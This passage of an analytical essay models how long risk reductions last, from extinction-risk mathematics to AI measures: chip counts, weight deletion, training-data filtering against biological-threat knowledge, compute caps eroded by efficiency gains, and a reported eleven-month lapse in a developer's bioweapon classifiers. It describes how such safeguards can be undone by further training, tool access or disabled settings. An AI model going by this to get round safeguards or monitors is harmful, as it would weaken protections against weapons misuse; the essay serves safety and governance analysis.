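If $w$ is 2% and $T$ is one year, the gain lasts 51 years on average. Raising the reversal time to five years adds only four years, while halving the yearly probability to 1% adds fifty. The reversal time matters more if a government is already keen to rearm. When $w$ is 50%, raising the reversal time from one year to five increases the average from three years to seven.

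The model understates the value of a long reversal time. A government may never start a project that would take ten years, and if it does, other countries have longer to notice and persuade it to stop. The yearly probability also won't stay constant, since a war or a new leader can raise it suddenly.

This matters for Iran because an attack can change both numbers. Padovan argues that the strikes gave Iran a stronger reason to want a bomb. Suppose, for illustration, that they lengthened the time to build one from four and a half months to ten and a half, but also raised the yearly probability of a decision to build from 5% to 10%. The average time before Iran had a bomb would fall from about 20 years to about 11. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the strikes might instead have convinced Iran's leaders that trying was too dangerous. So we can't tell from the estimated delay alone whether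 the attacks made an Iranian bomb less likely in the long run.

Whether anyone wants the hazard (the test of need) is therefore a fourth question to add to the three. The table applies all four to cases that would be hard to tell apart by asking only whether the danger had gone down.

| Case | Stock left | Upkeep needed | Knowledge remaining | Who wants the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Two official stocks of the virus | Guarding the stocks and checking DNA orders | The genome and methods for building related viruses | Almost nobody |
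| Iran, November 2026 | Unverified uranium and an unknown number of centrifuges | Inspections, which Iran blocks at the bombed sites | Most of it, though some leading scientists are dead | Disputed, and Iran denies wanting a bomb |
| Mirror bacteria | None | Restraint by researchers and funders | Incomplete but growing | Few people, after the 2024 warning |
| South Africa's bombs | Enriched uranium but no weapons | Continued inspections | Fading as former staff age | No sign that the government does |

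## How much a longer-lasting gain is worth

The town's guard and the thicker tank wall were easy to compare because each had a known lifetime. Most gains don't have one, so a fair comparison has to allow for the chance of losing the gain in any given year.

### Adding up the years

Suppose a measure reduces the yearly risk of a catastrophe by $d$, and at the end of each year there is a probability $L$ that it lapses and never comes back. In the first year the measure avoids the full $d$. It has a probability $1-L$ of still working in the second year, $(1-L)^2$ in the third, and so on. On average, the risk it avoids over $T$ years is therefore about

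$$A = d\left[1+(1-L)+(1-L)^2+\dots+(1-L)^{T-1}\right] = d\,\frac{1-(1-L)^T}{L}.$$

If the measure can't lapse, every term in the brackets is 1 and the total is $dT$.

For a removed hazard, the reversal time also counts. If it is $R$ years and the yearly probability of a decision to rebuild is $w$, the gain lasts at least $R$ years, and the risk avoided is

$$A = d\left[R+\frac{1-(1-w)^{T-R}}{w}\right].$$

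Overtaking shrinks a barrier's effect gradually. If the effect halves every two years, each year it falls to about 71% of its level the year before, so 0.71 replaces $1-L$ in the first formula.

The table compares five gains over 50 years. The inputs are invented, and each gain starts by cutting the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points.

| Gain | Risk avoided over 50 years, in percentage points |
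|---|---|
| A measure that never lapses | 5 |
| A removal with a 5% yearly chance of a decision to rebuild and a ten-year reversal time | 2.7 |
| A barrier with a 5% lapse rate | 1.85 |
| A barrier with a 20% lapse rate | 0.5 |
| A barrier whose effect halves every two years | 0.34 |

These gains differ much less at first. After five years, the permanent measure has avoided 0.5 points of risk and the barrier with a 20% lapse rate about 0.34. After 50 years, the permanent measure has avoided ten times as much risk as the barrier, so the barrier would have had to cut the yearly risk by a full percentage point at the start to match it.

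Better upkeep helps most, proportionally, when a barrier is fragile. Halving the 20% lapse rate would nearly double the risk avoided, from 0.5 points to 1. Halving the 5% lapse rate would raise it by a little over half, from 1.85 points to 2.9, because that barrier was already likely to last for much of the 50 years. The barrier in the last row never lapses, so ordinary upkeep doesn't help it, but lengthening its halving time to four years would raise the risk avoided to 0.63 points.

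Adding up yearly reductions in risk overstates the total reduction if the catastrophe can happen only once. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.2% and a measure halves it for 50 years. The chance of a catastrophe over the 50 years falls from 9.5% to 4.9%, a reduction of 4.6 points, whereas adding up the yearly reductions gives 5. The error is small here, but it grows with the level of risk and the length of time, and for human extinction it can change the answer completely.

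### A simple model of extinction

The philosopher Toby Ord described a basic way to value a cut in extinction risk in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014). The value comes out as "large, but not overwhelming". Another philosopher, David Thorstad, builds on the model in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He divides the future into centuries and makes three assumptions. Each century that people survive has the same value $v$, the risk of extinction in each century is always $r$, and nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is then

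$$V = v\left[(1-r)+(1-r)^2+\dots\right] = v\,\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% a century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction $f$ but don't affect any later risk. Their chance of surviving the century rises by $fr$. Survival is worth $v$ for this century plus $V$ for the ones after it, which adds up to $v/r$. The cut is therefore worth

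$$fr\times\frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper explains that when the risk is high, the future is likely to be short anyway, and when the risk is low, halving it doesn't prevent much. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century.

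A cut that lasts for ever is worth more:

$$\frac{v}{r}\cdot\frac{f}{1-f}.$$

Permanently halving a risk of 20% per century raises the value of the future from four centuries to nine. This gain of five centuries is ten times the gain from halving the risk for only one century.

In general, the permanent cut is worth $1/[r(1-f)]$ times as much as the temporary one. If the risk were 2% a century instead of 20%, a permanent halving would be worth a hundred times as much as a halving for one century. A permanent cut has a greater advantage in a safer world because people are more likely to survive long enough to benefit from its later years.

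The same reasoning gives the value of a cut that lasts for $P$ centuries:

$$\frac{v}{r}\cdot\frac{f}{1-f}\left[1-\bigl(1-(1-f)r\bigr)^P\right].$$

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, halving it for five centuries adds about two centuries to humanity's expected survival, and halving it for ten adds about 3.3. The first century of the reduction adds 0.5 centuries and the tenth adds only 0.19, because people may well be extinct by then.

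Thorstad uses the model to argue against the claim that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value. Many people who make this claim also think the risk is very high, but he shows that a high risk makes the claim harder to support. At a risk of 20% a century, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of the value of one century. Reducing risk is worth more if later centuries are more valuable than this one, but this makes a large difference mainly when the risk is low. Suppose the value of each century grows with the square of its number, so that century 10 is worth 100 times as much as century 1. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times the value of this century if the risk is 20% a century, and 495 times if it is 2%.

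He also doubts that people today can reduce risks in the distant future. They might found an institution that lasts several centuries, but he finds it hard to believe that one could last millions of years. Reducing risk for a shorter time wouldn't have astronomical value, because even removing all risk for ten centuries would be worth only as much as ten centuries.

### Counting persistence in years

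A century is too long a unit for most real safety measures. Muñoz Morán's model for Rethink Priorities uses years and lets the duration of a risk reduction vary. It combines four paths for risk with five for the value of the future, for 20 scenarios. Risk can stay constant, decline steadily, or be high during either one or two limited eras. The value of each year can stay constant, grow at one of three speeds, or grow rapidly and then level off.

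The table shows three of the scenarios, all with constant value. In each, somebody cuts the risk by a ten-thousandth of its level. The results are in days of life in a world like that of 2023, converted from Muñoz Morán's figures in years.

| How long the cut lasts | Constant risk | One dangerous era | Two dangerous eras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 5 years | 0.18 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
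| 50 years | 1.7 | 32 | 26 |
| 500 years | 11 | 76 | 62 |
| 2,000 years | 16 | 114 | 139 |

The longer a cut in risk lasts, the less each extra year adds to its value. With constant risk, a cut that lasts 50 years is worth 47 times as much as one that lasts a single year, but going from 50 years to 500 multiplies the value by only about six. The formula for $P$ periods gives the same figures if the yearly risk is 0.22%, or about 20% a century. At that risk, a cut that lasts forever is worth hardly more than one that lasts 2,000 years.

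If risk is constant, the hundred-and-first year of a gain is worth about 80% as much as the second, because humanity has about an 80% chance of surviving the century between them. This difference is smaller than Muñoz Morán suggests in concluding that an extra year is much more valuable for a gain that lasts one year than for one that lasts a hundred. For gains that last a few decades, doubling how long they last still nearly doubles their value.

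Muñoz Morán suggests that reductions in risk are unlikely to last more than 50 years, though this is a hypothesis rather than a measurement. Some actions might reduce risk by a lot or for a long time, but actions that do both are probably rare. Political and technological changes can weaken a measure, and somebody else would probably have done something similar eventually. The American state policies that Freitas-Groff studied often lasted longer than 50 years, but keeping a policy in force is easier than keeping extinction risk low.

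Assumptions about the future can matter even more than how long a reduction in risk lasts. If there is one dangerous era and the value of each year stays constant, a reduction that lasts five years is worth about three days. If value instead grows with the cube of time, as it might if people spread through space in every direction, the same reduction is worth about 55,000 years. The model is therefore more useful for comparing reductions of different lengths within one scenario than for estimating what any one of them is worth.

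### Period risk and total risk

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad argues that advocates of reducing extinction risk often work with the wrong kind of risk. Period risk is the probability of a catastrophe in one stretch of time, such as a century. If it is $r$ in every period, the total risk over $N$ periods is

$$1-(1-r)^N.$$

His main example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That would allow about $10^{16}$ future lives. Bostrom calculated that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or $10^{-8}$, would be worth at least 100 million lives, since $10^{16}\times10^{-8}=10^8$.

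Thorstad accepts that this isn't strictly false but thinks it is misleading. The calculation works only for a cut in the total risk over a billion years, which is ten million centuries. For people to have even a $10^{-8}$ chance of surviving that long, the risk in each century would have to stay below about two in a million. Many of the advocates he has in mind put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, about a hundred thousand times higher. So a cut that sounds tiny would require an enormous improvement in safety that lasted through millions of centuries.

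The same $10^{-8}$ reduction in risk is worth far less if it applies only to this century. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century and an action lowers the current century's risk by $10^{-8}$. In the simple model, surviving this century is worth $v/r$, or the value of five centuries. With a billion lives in each century, that is five billion lives, so the action saves 50 lives on average instead of 100 million.

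Whether spending to reduce a risk looks better than giving to global health charities can depend on how long the reduction lasts. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. In their most favourable case, this cost about 13 cents for each year of life saved. Thorstad points out that they ignored other causes of extinction. When he includes these, with a total risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to $50. When he also assumes that the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, rather than in every century, it rises to $250. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, which is between those last two figures.

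Thorstad prefers period risk because people have some control over the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but very little over the risk a thousand centuries from now. To keep the total risk low, each generation would have to make sacrifices mainly to benefit later ones. Earlier generations couldn't check that their descendants were making these sacrifices, or punish them if they stopped. A barrier that has to last a thousand centuries therefore depends mostly on maintenance by people who never agreed to do it.

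Permanently destroying a hazard lowers the risk in every period in which it could have done harm, so it is reasonable to count that gain in later periods. But it is a mistake to treat a gain as permanent without giving a reason to expect it to last.

### A short dangerous era

Period risk and total risk are nearly the same if almost all the danger falls in one period. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% this century and zero afterwards. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of surviving indefinitely from 80% to 90%. A permanent halving has the same effect, because there is no later risk to reduce.

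Philosophers call the idea that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Thorstad agrees that it could make a temporary gain extremely valuable, and adds it to the simple model. Suppose the risk is $r$ for $N$ centuries and then drops for good to a much lower level, at which the future is worth $V_{\rm safe}$. Cutting the risk by a fraction $f$ in the first century only is worth

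$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right]+fr(1-r)^{N-1}V_{\rm safe}.$$

The first part is at most one century. The second can be huge because it includes the whole safe future, but it shrinks as $N$ grows, since people who survive the first dangerous century still have to survive the others.

If the risk stays at 20% forever, cutting it by a tenth for one century is worth a tenth of a century. If the danger lasts only two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1%, the same cut is worth 16 centuries. Its value drops to 2.8 centuries if the danger lasts ten centuries, and to a tenth of a century again if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for that person to spend a lot on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

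A temporary gain is as good as a permanent one only if it lasts as long as the danger. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the next five centuries and zero after that. People then have a 33% chance of getting through all five. Halving the risk in the first century raises that chance to 37%, but halving it in all five raises the chance to 59%, a gain more than six times as large.

Even within a single century, a reduction in risk is worth more if it lasts longer. In one of Muñoz Morán's examples, the risk is about 0.22% a year for a century and 0.01% a year after that, in a universe that lasts 10,000 years. Halving the risk for five years is worth about 29 years of life in a world like today's. On the same assumptions, halving it for the whole dangerous century would be worth about 600 years.

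### Will the danger end soon?

*Duration of the time of perils* quotes Carl Shulman's argument that extinction risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection and sterilisation to protect them from dangerous germs. His full list of protections also includes space settlements and well-behaved AI that can block dangerous AI. It appears in the discussion under *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online version of Thorstad's argument.

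Several items on this list are barriers, so the safe era might last only as long as somebody maintained them. Shulman answers that technology could also make policies very stable. For example, the same AI systems might enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

He doesn't need to be sure that any of this will happen. Suppose the risk is 20% per century, with a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% after two centuries and a 90% chance that it never falls. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7 centuries on average, 17 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. Even a 1% chance of that fall would more than double the value of the cut.

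Another participant in the same discussion objects to assuming that risk is constant. If people are still alive in 80 centuries, the risk was probably lower all along than it had seemed. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century. The average risk for this century is then about 10%, but survivors ten centuries from now could put their own at about 2%, because people probably would not have survived that long if the risk were 20%.

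This is a good reason to expect survivors to face less risk, but it doesn't make a temporary gain more valuable in the simple model. Halving the risk for one century is worth half a century in both the dangerous world and the safe one, so its average value is also half a century. Multiplying the average risk by the average value of the future would give about 25 centuries, which is fifty times too much. A further comment in the discussion warns against this error, which combines the large risk of one world with the long future of the other. A temporary gain can have great value only if the risk is high now and falls later in the same world.

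Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds little explanation of how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the biggest risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that countries tend to spend too little on protection that benefits everyone. Settlements on other planets could help people survive an asteroid impact, but he thinks they would do much less against engineered diseases in the next few centuries. He leaves aside the argument that AI could end the dangerous era because it raises too many questions for one paper.

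In his replies to readers, he concedes that even a one-in-a-million chance of a short dangerous era followed by lasting safety could, on many assumptions, give risk reduction astronomical value. But he thinks supporters still need a positive argument for giving this scenario that much probability. The scenario is an unusual prediction because the risk would have to rise, fall almost to zero and then stay there forever.

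The risk might instead fall for a while and then rise again when people invent something else dangerous, which would give long-lasting gains back some of their advantage. In Muñoz Morán's figures, adding a second dangerous era takes almost a fifth off the value of a cut in risk that lasts five years, because people who survive the first era may die in the second. But it adds about a fifth to the value of a cut that lasts 2,000 years, presumably because that cut is still in effect when the danger returns.

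## What can be removed in AI, and what knowledge remains

Removing a hazard often reduces risk for longer than guarding it does, but it isn't obvious what to remove in AI. The hazard is a model that can do serious harm. People could destroy the chips that train and run such models, delete a model's weights, or train a model so that it never acquires the dangerous ability. These options differ in how complete the removal is, how well anyone could verify it, and how much people would miss what they gave up.

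### Chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, because states that controlled uranium could limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Chips may be more like centrifuges, since both are used to make the hazard without becoming part of it. But a model needs chips to run as well as to train, whereas a finished bomb no longer needs centrifuges.

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that a few factories make almost all the most powerful ones, and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development. The largest known data centre has as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, which researchers use as a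 unit, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

A count can still miss chips that smugglers have moved or that governments keep at military sites. The number of missing chips matters, rather than the share. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. If the world had ten million chips and inspectors found 99%, the missing 100,000 could be enough to train one. Running a finished model takes only a few chips, so destroying most chips would do much more to prevent new training than to stop people using existing models.

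How long the gain would last depends on what else governments destroyed. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, if governments scrapped every AI chip but left the factories running, nine months of new sales would match all earlier sales combined. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments also dismantled the factories and their suppliers. They don't propose going that far, because they consider some AI systems already in use safe, and those systems run on the same chips.

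Chips also fail or become obsolete, so a hidden stock would lose value if its owner couldn't replace it. Most owners can replace their chips with better ones. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. An obsolete chip may still be useful to someone else, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that checking whether owners scrap their old chips is one of the harder policy problems.

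### Weights

A model's weights are a file, so a developer can delete its own copy quickly, but it is hard to know whether other copies exist. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open-weight models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He argues that once other governments know about a model, nobody may be able to prove to them that every copy has been deleted, even if it has. The forgotten smallpox vials near Washington posed a similar problem, but files are harder to account for because a thief can copy weights without removing the original, whereas a stolen warhead would be missing from an inventory.

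Publishing a model's weights ends any realistic chance of removing it completely. The developer can take down the download page but can't reach the copies on other people's computers, and releasing a safer version doesn't make anyone delete the old one. Unlike CFC-11, which eventually breaks down, the weights last as long as somebody keeps a copy. Many governments are concerned about the lack of safeguards on openly available models, according to the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*.

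Deleting a model that never leaked may not help for long either, because other developers can train a similar one. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills. If those gaps persist, an open-weight model may roughly match the deleted one within about half a year.

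Barnett therefore thinks it would be far cheaper not to train such models at all. Once one exists, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips that could run it. He rates the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse, but losing track of the world's chips as only "difficult". Not training the model resembles the restraint scientists have urged over mirror bacteria, since neither leaves a stock for anyone to find later.

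### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Safeguards that developers add after training are generally easier to undo, because the dangerous ability is still in the weights. They can instead try to keep the model from acquiring that ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested this for knowledge related to biological threats, and its result is the closest thing to removing a hazard from a model.

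The team searched the text that the language model would learn from for documents containing at least two technical terms from a list. Their stricter filter removed all of these documents, which made up about 8% of the text for the main stage of training and 9% for a shorter final stage. In the final stage, a milder filter passed the documents to a second program that put the harmless ones back, so only about 5% of that stage's text was removed. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

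The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They tested the models on harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. On one form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, since it can fail a test for other reasons. The team therefore trained the models further on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustment to the weights) and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. This is better evidence of removal than the test scores, because if the knowledge had only been suppressed, the further training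 would probably have restored it quickly.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to do a hundred could do several thousand more at little extra cost. They think suitable text would be harder to obtain, since the harmless stand-in alone cost its makers more than $200,000. Filtering therefore makes the hazard harder to restore, but nobody knows how much harder for a real hazard.

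Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using information that somebody supplies. The team wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each, and filtered and unfiltered models both did well. A model that can search the internet might therefore find what it never learned. Adding a second kind of safeguard helped, but no combination the team tried withstood every attack. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of safety methods, concludes that access to outside tools limits what any change to training can guarantee.

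Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than for removing tendencies. When other researchers filtered out abusive text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may need to recognise abuse to avoid it, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents that a developer can leave out.

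Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In their largest model, this reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have, compared with about a 30-fold cut for removing whole documents. Filtering also worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, but their largest had 1.8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading systems.

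GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from the occasional French phrases in English web pages. A filter that misses a small amount of text may therefore leave more knowledge than its error rate suggests. A capable model might even work out dangerous facts from harmless ones, a possibility that *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved. The paper also raises the question of whether filtering can separate overlapping skills, such as attacking and defending computer systems. Someone who can find a security flaw to fix it may also be able to exploit it, so removing the knowledge used in attacks could also remove knowledge that people need for defence.

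In autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, wrote that the paper had made filtering look too good. In 2025 he had argued that a model which needed the right documents would give an attacker little help, because an attacker who had those documents could read them. He no longer finds this convincing, since AI now helps him greatly with programming even though he already knows how to program. He expects heavy filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable.

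A published model's weights don't change, so it won't get better at working around the facts filtered out of its training data unless somebody trains it further. But a later model with the same gaps might reason well enough to do without those facts, which would be a case of overtaking.

### How better methods weaken a compute cap

The enabling knowledge in AI includes how to design models, prepare data and organise training. Researchers have published many of these methods, so the knowledge of how to make another model remains after one is deleted.

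Some of the skill in AI research is still tacit. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that thousands or tens of thousands of people can help advance the most capable AI. If they stopped working, some of their skill might fade, as it could among bomb designers. But AI systems are doing a growing share of this research. If a model learned the skill, people retiring would not erase it, and anyone with access to the model's file could copy it.

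New methods can also weaken a barrier that doesn't depend on secrecy. A compute cap limits the number of calculations a developer may use to train one model. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with fewer calculations, an improvement that researchers call algorithmic efficiency. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a fixed cap $C$ permits after $t$ years as much effective training as

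$$E(t) = C\,g^t$$

would have allowed at the start. The time until it permits $m$ times as much is

$$t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}.$$

If efficiency triples every year, a fixed cap permits ten times as much effective training after $\ln 10/\ln 3 \approx 2.1$ years. This also counts as overtaking, because the rule is still in force.

The real rate is uncertain. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of 4.5 to 14.3 months for this halving time. It also reports that better algorithms cut the price of using open-weight models on a set of hard science questions by a similar factor, 3.2 a year.

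Newer estimates tend to be higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of ability by combining their results on 38 tests. They estimated how much of the improvement extra compute could explain and attributed the rest to efficiency. Their central estimate is that efficiency improves sixfold a year, but this depends heavily on how much they assume compute helps. They estimated that effect from three families of Meta's Llama models. Two families implied efficiency gains of four and five times a year, and the third implied 20 times.

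In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess was a factor of about ten a year, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50. He added that his answer might vary from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of these estimates, a factor of 60. It measures the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of ability. Matching a level may be easier than reaching it first, because developers can learn from existing models.

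All these figures come from a period when developers were also using much more compute, which may have inflated them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the transformer, a design that replaced an older kind of network, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as training runs grow. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 6 in a very small run and 26 in a run thirty times larger.

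A cap that kept training runs small would also hold back efficiency gains that depend on scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports a breakdown in which efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, but improvements that work equally well at any scale contributed only 2.6-fold, or about 9% a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly factor | Time until a fixed cap permits ten times the effective training |
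|---|---|---|
| Gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09 | About 26 years |
| All gains in language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 2.3 years |
| Combined test results, 2025 | 6 | 1.3 years |
| Ho's best guess, February 2026 | 10 | 1 year |
| Catching up with existing models | 60 | 7 months |

It would be unwise to count on 26 years. The experiments behind the scale-dependent figures used small models, so the researchers had to extrapolate a long way. The experiments also largely left out improvements in data, which Ho thinks explain much of the recent progress. Researchers would also adapt to a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long-term limit on compute could lead them to develop methods that make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do.

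A cap on training also does not limit other ways to make models more capable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a model may perform better without extra training if it uses more compute each time someone runs it. The paper cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk changes quickly.

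Gains in training efficiency also make hidden chips more useful. Suppose a fifth of a secret stock breaks down every year and the owner can't replace it. If efficiency triples in a year, the remaining chips can do $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$ times as much effective training as the whole stock could before. If the owner can instead buy new chips, and their performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, the cost of training a model of given ability falls about 4.5-fold a year.

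### Limits on research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose dealing with this through a treaty that restricts research as well as compute. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Anyone who owned more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

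Without limits on research, these thresholds would weaken quickly. If efficiency tripled every year, then after 4.2 years a run of $10^{22}$ operations would achieve what takes $10^{24}$ today. Developers could then do without permission what the treaty had banned. The coalition could lower its thresholds to keep up, but inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips. After about two and a half years, a single H100 could do what takes 16 today. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, identifies detecting hidden computing capacity as the task most likely to fail as thresholds drop.

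Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, which would give inspectors little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A different way of building AI might need so little compute that no cap on compute could contain it. During the halt, which could last for decades, they would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade the treaty, but allow work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

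To enforce this, Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and software that checks companies' code for banned work. Some have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets its members demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory at short notice, but none ever has.

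AI research is much harder to detect than a nuclear plant. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had made about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every such group of chips. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers would eventually need more chips to find out which ideas were worth using. The small number of experts also makes monitoring easier, unless they move to a country outside the treaty or AI systems take over their work.

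Scher informally guesses that a ban would reduce effort on this research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a cap that would have permitted ten times the effective training after 2.1 years would take 21 years to do so. Progress might slow less than that, because the people who carried on could be the most determined or have a government's support. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves the effect of research bans to future work.

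Restricting research would hold back science considerably. Scher and colleagues call it "controversial and normally a bad idea", and accept that their treaty would give up useful AI abilities, expose sensitive information to inspectors and create powers that governments could abuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier research agenda from MIRI, also lists slower benefits from AI as a drawback of a halt. It still favours a halt over the alternatives it considers, because it judges that continued development is likely to end in catastrophe. Someone who thinks catastrophe much less likely could accept all the reasoning about compute caps and still find the drawbacks too great.

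The ban could also slow safety research. Each *Deep Ignorance* model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training one took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, enough to require approval under the treaty. Inspectors would also check that such runs used only approved methods. The coalition could approve a new safety technique, but its developers would have to wait while inspectors judged whether it might also make models more capable.

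Even a well-enforced halt might be quick to reverse. A ban on new research doesn't erase published methods, and researchers could keep many of their skills through permitted work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if chips aren't destroyed, a country that abandoned the treaty might be able to build superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to intervene.

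## AI safeguards, company commitments and laws that need upkeep

No treaty limits AI research in the way Scher and colleagues propose, and developers keep training more capable models. People therefore rely mostly on barriers, and how a barrier fails depends largely on who maintains it.

A developer can filter its model's answers and protect its weights on its own. Other measures, such as slowing down to finish safety work, are hard for one company to keep up if its competitors don't slow down too. Governments can require every company to take such measures, but they usually take longer to act.

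| Who must maintain the barrier | Examples | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | Filters, monitoring, protection of the weights | Overtaking, as models and attackers become more capable |
| The industry | Promises to pause, shared limits on capability | Lapse, because a company that keeps its promise may fall behind one that doesn't |
| A state, by executive order | Orders to report safety tests | Lapse, when the government changes |
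| A state, by legislation | Duties to publish safety plans, audits, fines | Overtaking, because the law stays the same while the technology changes |

These are only tendencies. A developer's own safeguards can also lapse through a simple mistake.

### A filter that was off for eleven months

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses programs called classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. But until April 2026, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), the classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors test and rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms, and they had around 133 million exchanges with them.

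The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so a suspicious exchange left no record to review. Similarly, nobody could tell from ordinary use that the switch on the petrol tank at Buncefield wasn't working.

Anthropic later had one of its models check every message sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from attempts to test the safeguards. This suggests that few contractors, if any, were looking for a weapon. But Anthropic accepts that before April 2026, someone looking for one could probably have got a job with one of the firms that supplied the contractors.

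Simple maintenance might have caught this lapse. If engineers had sent a harmless test request through every route each day, they would probably have noticed within a day that one route had no filter.

### How a penalty weakened a monitor

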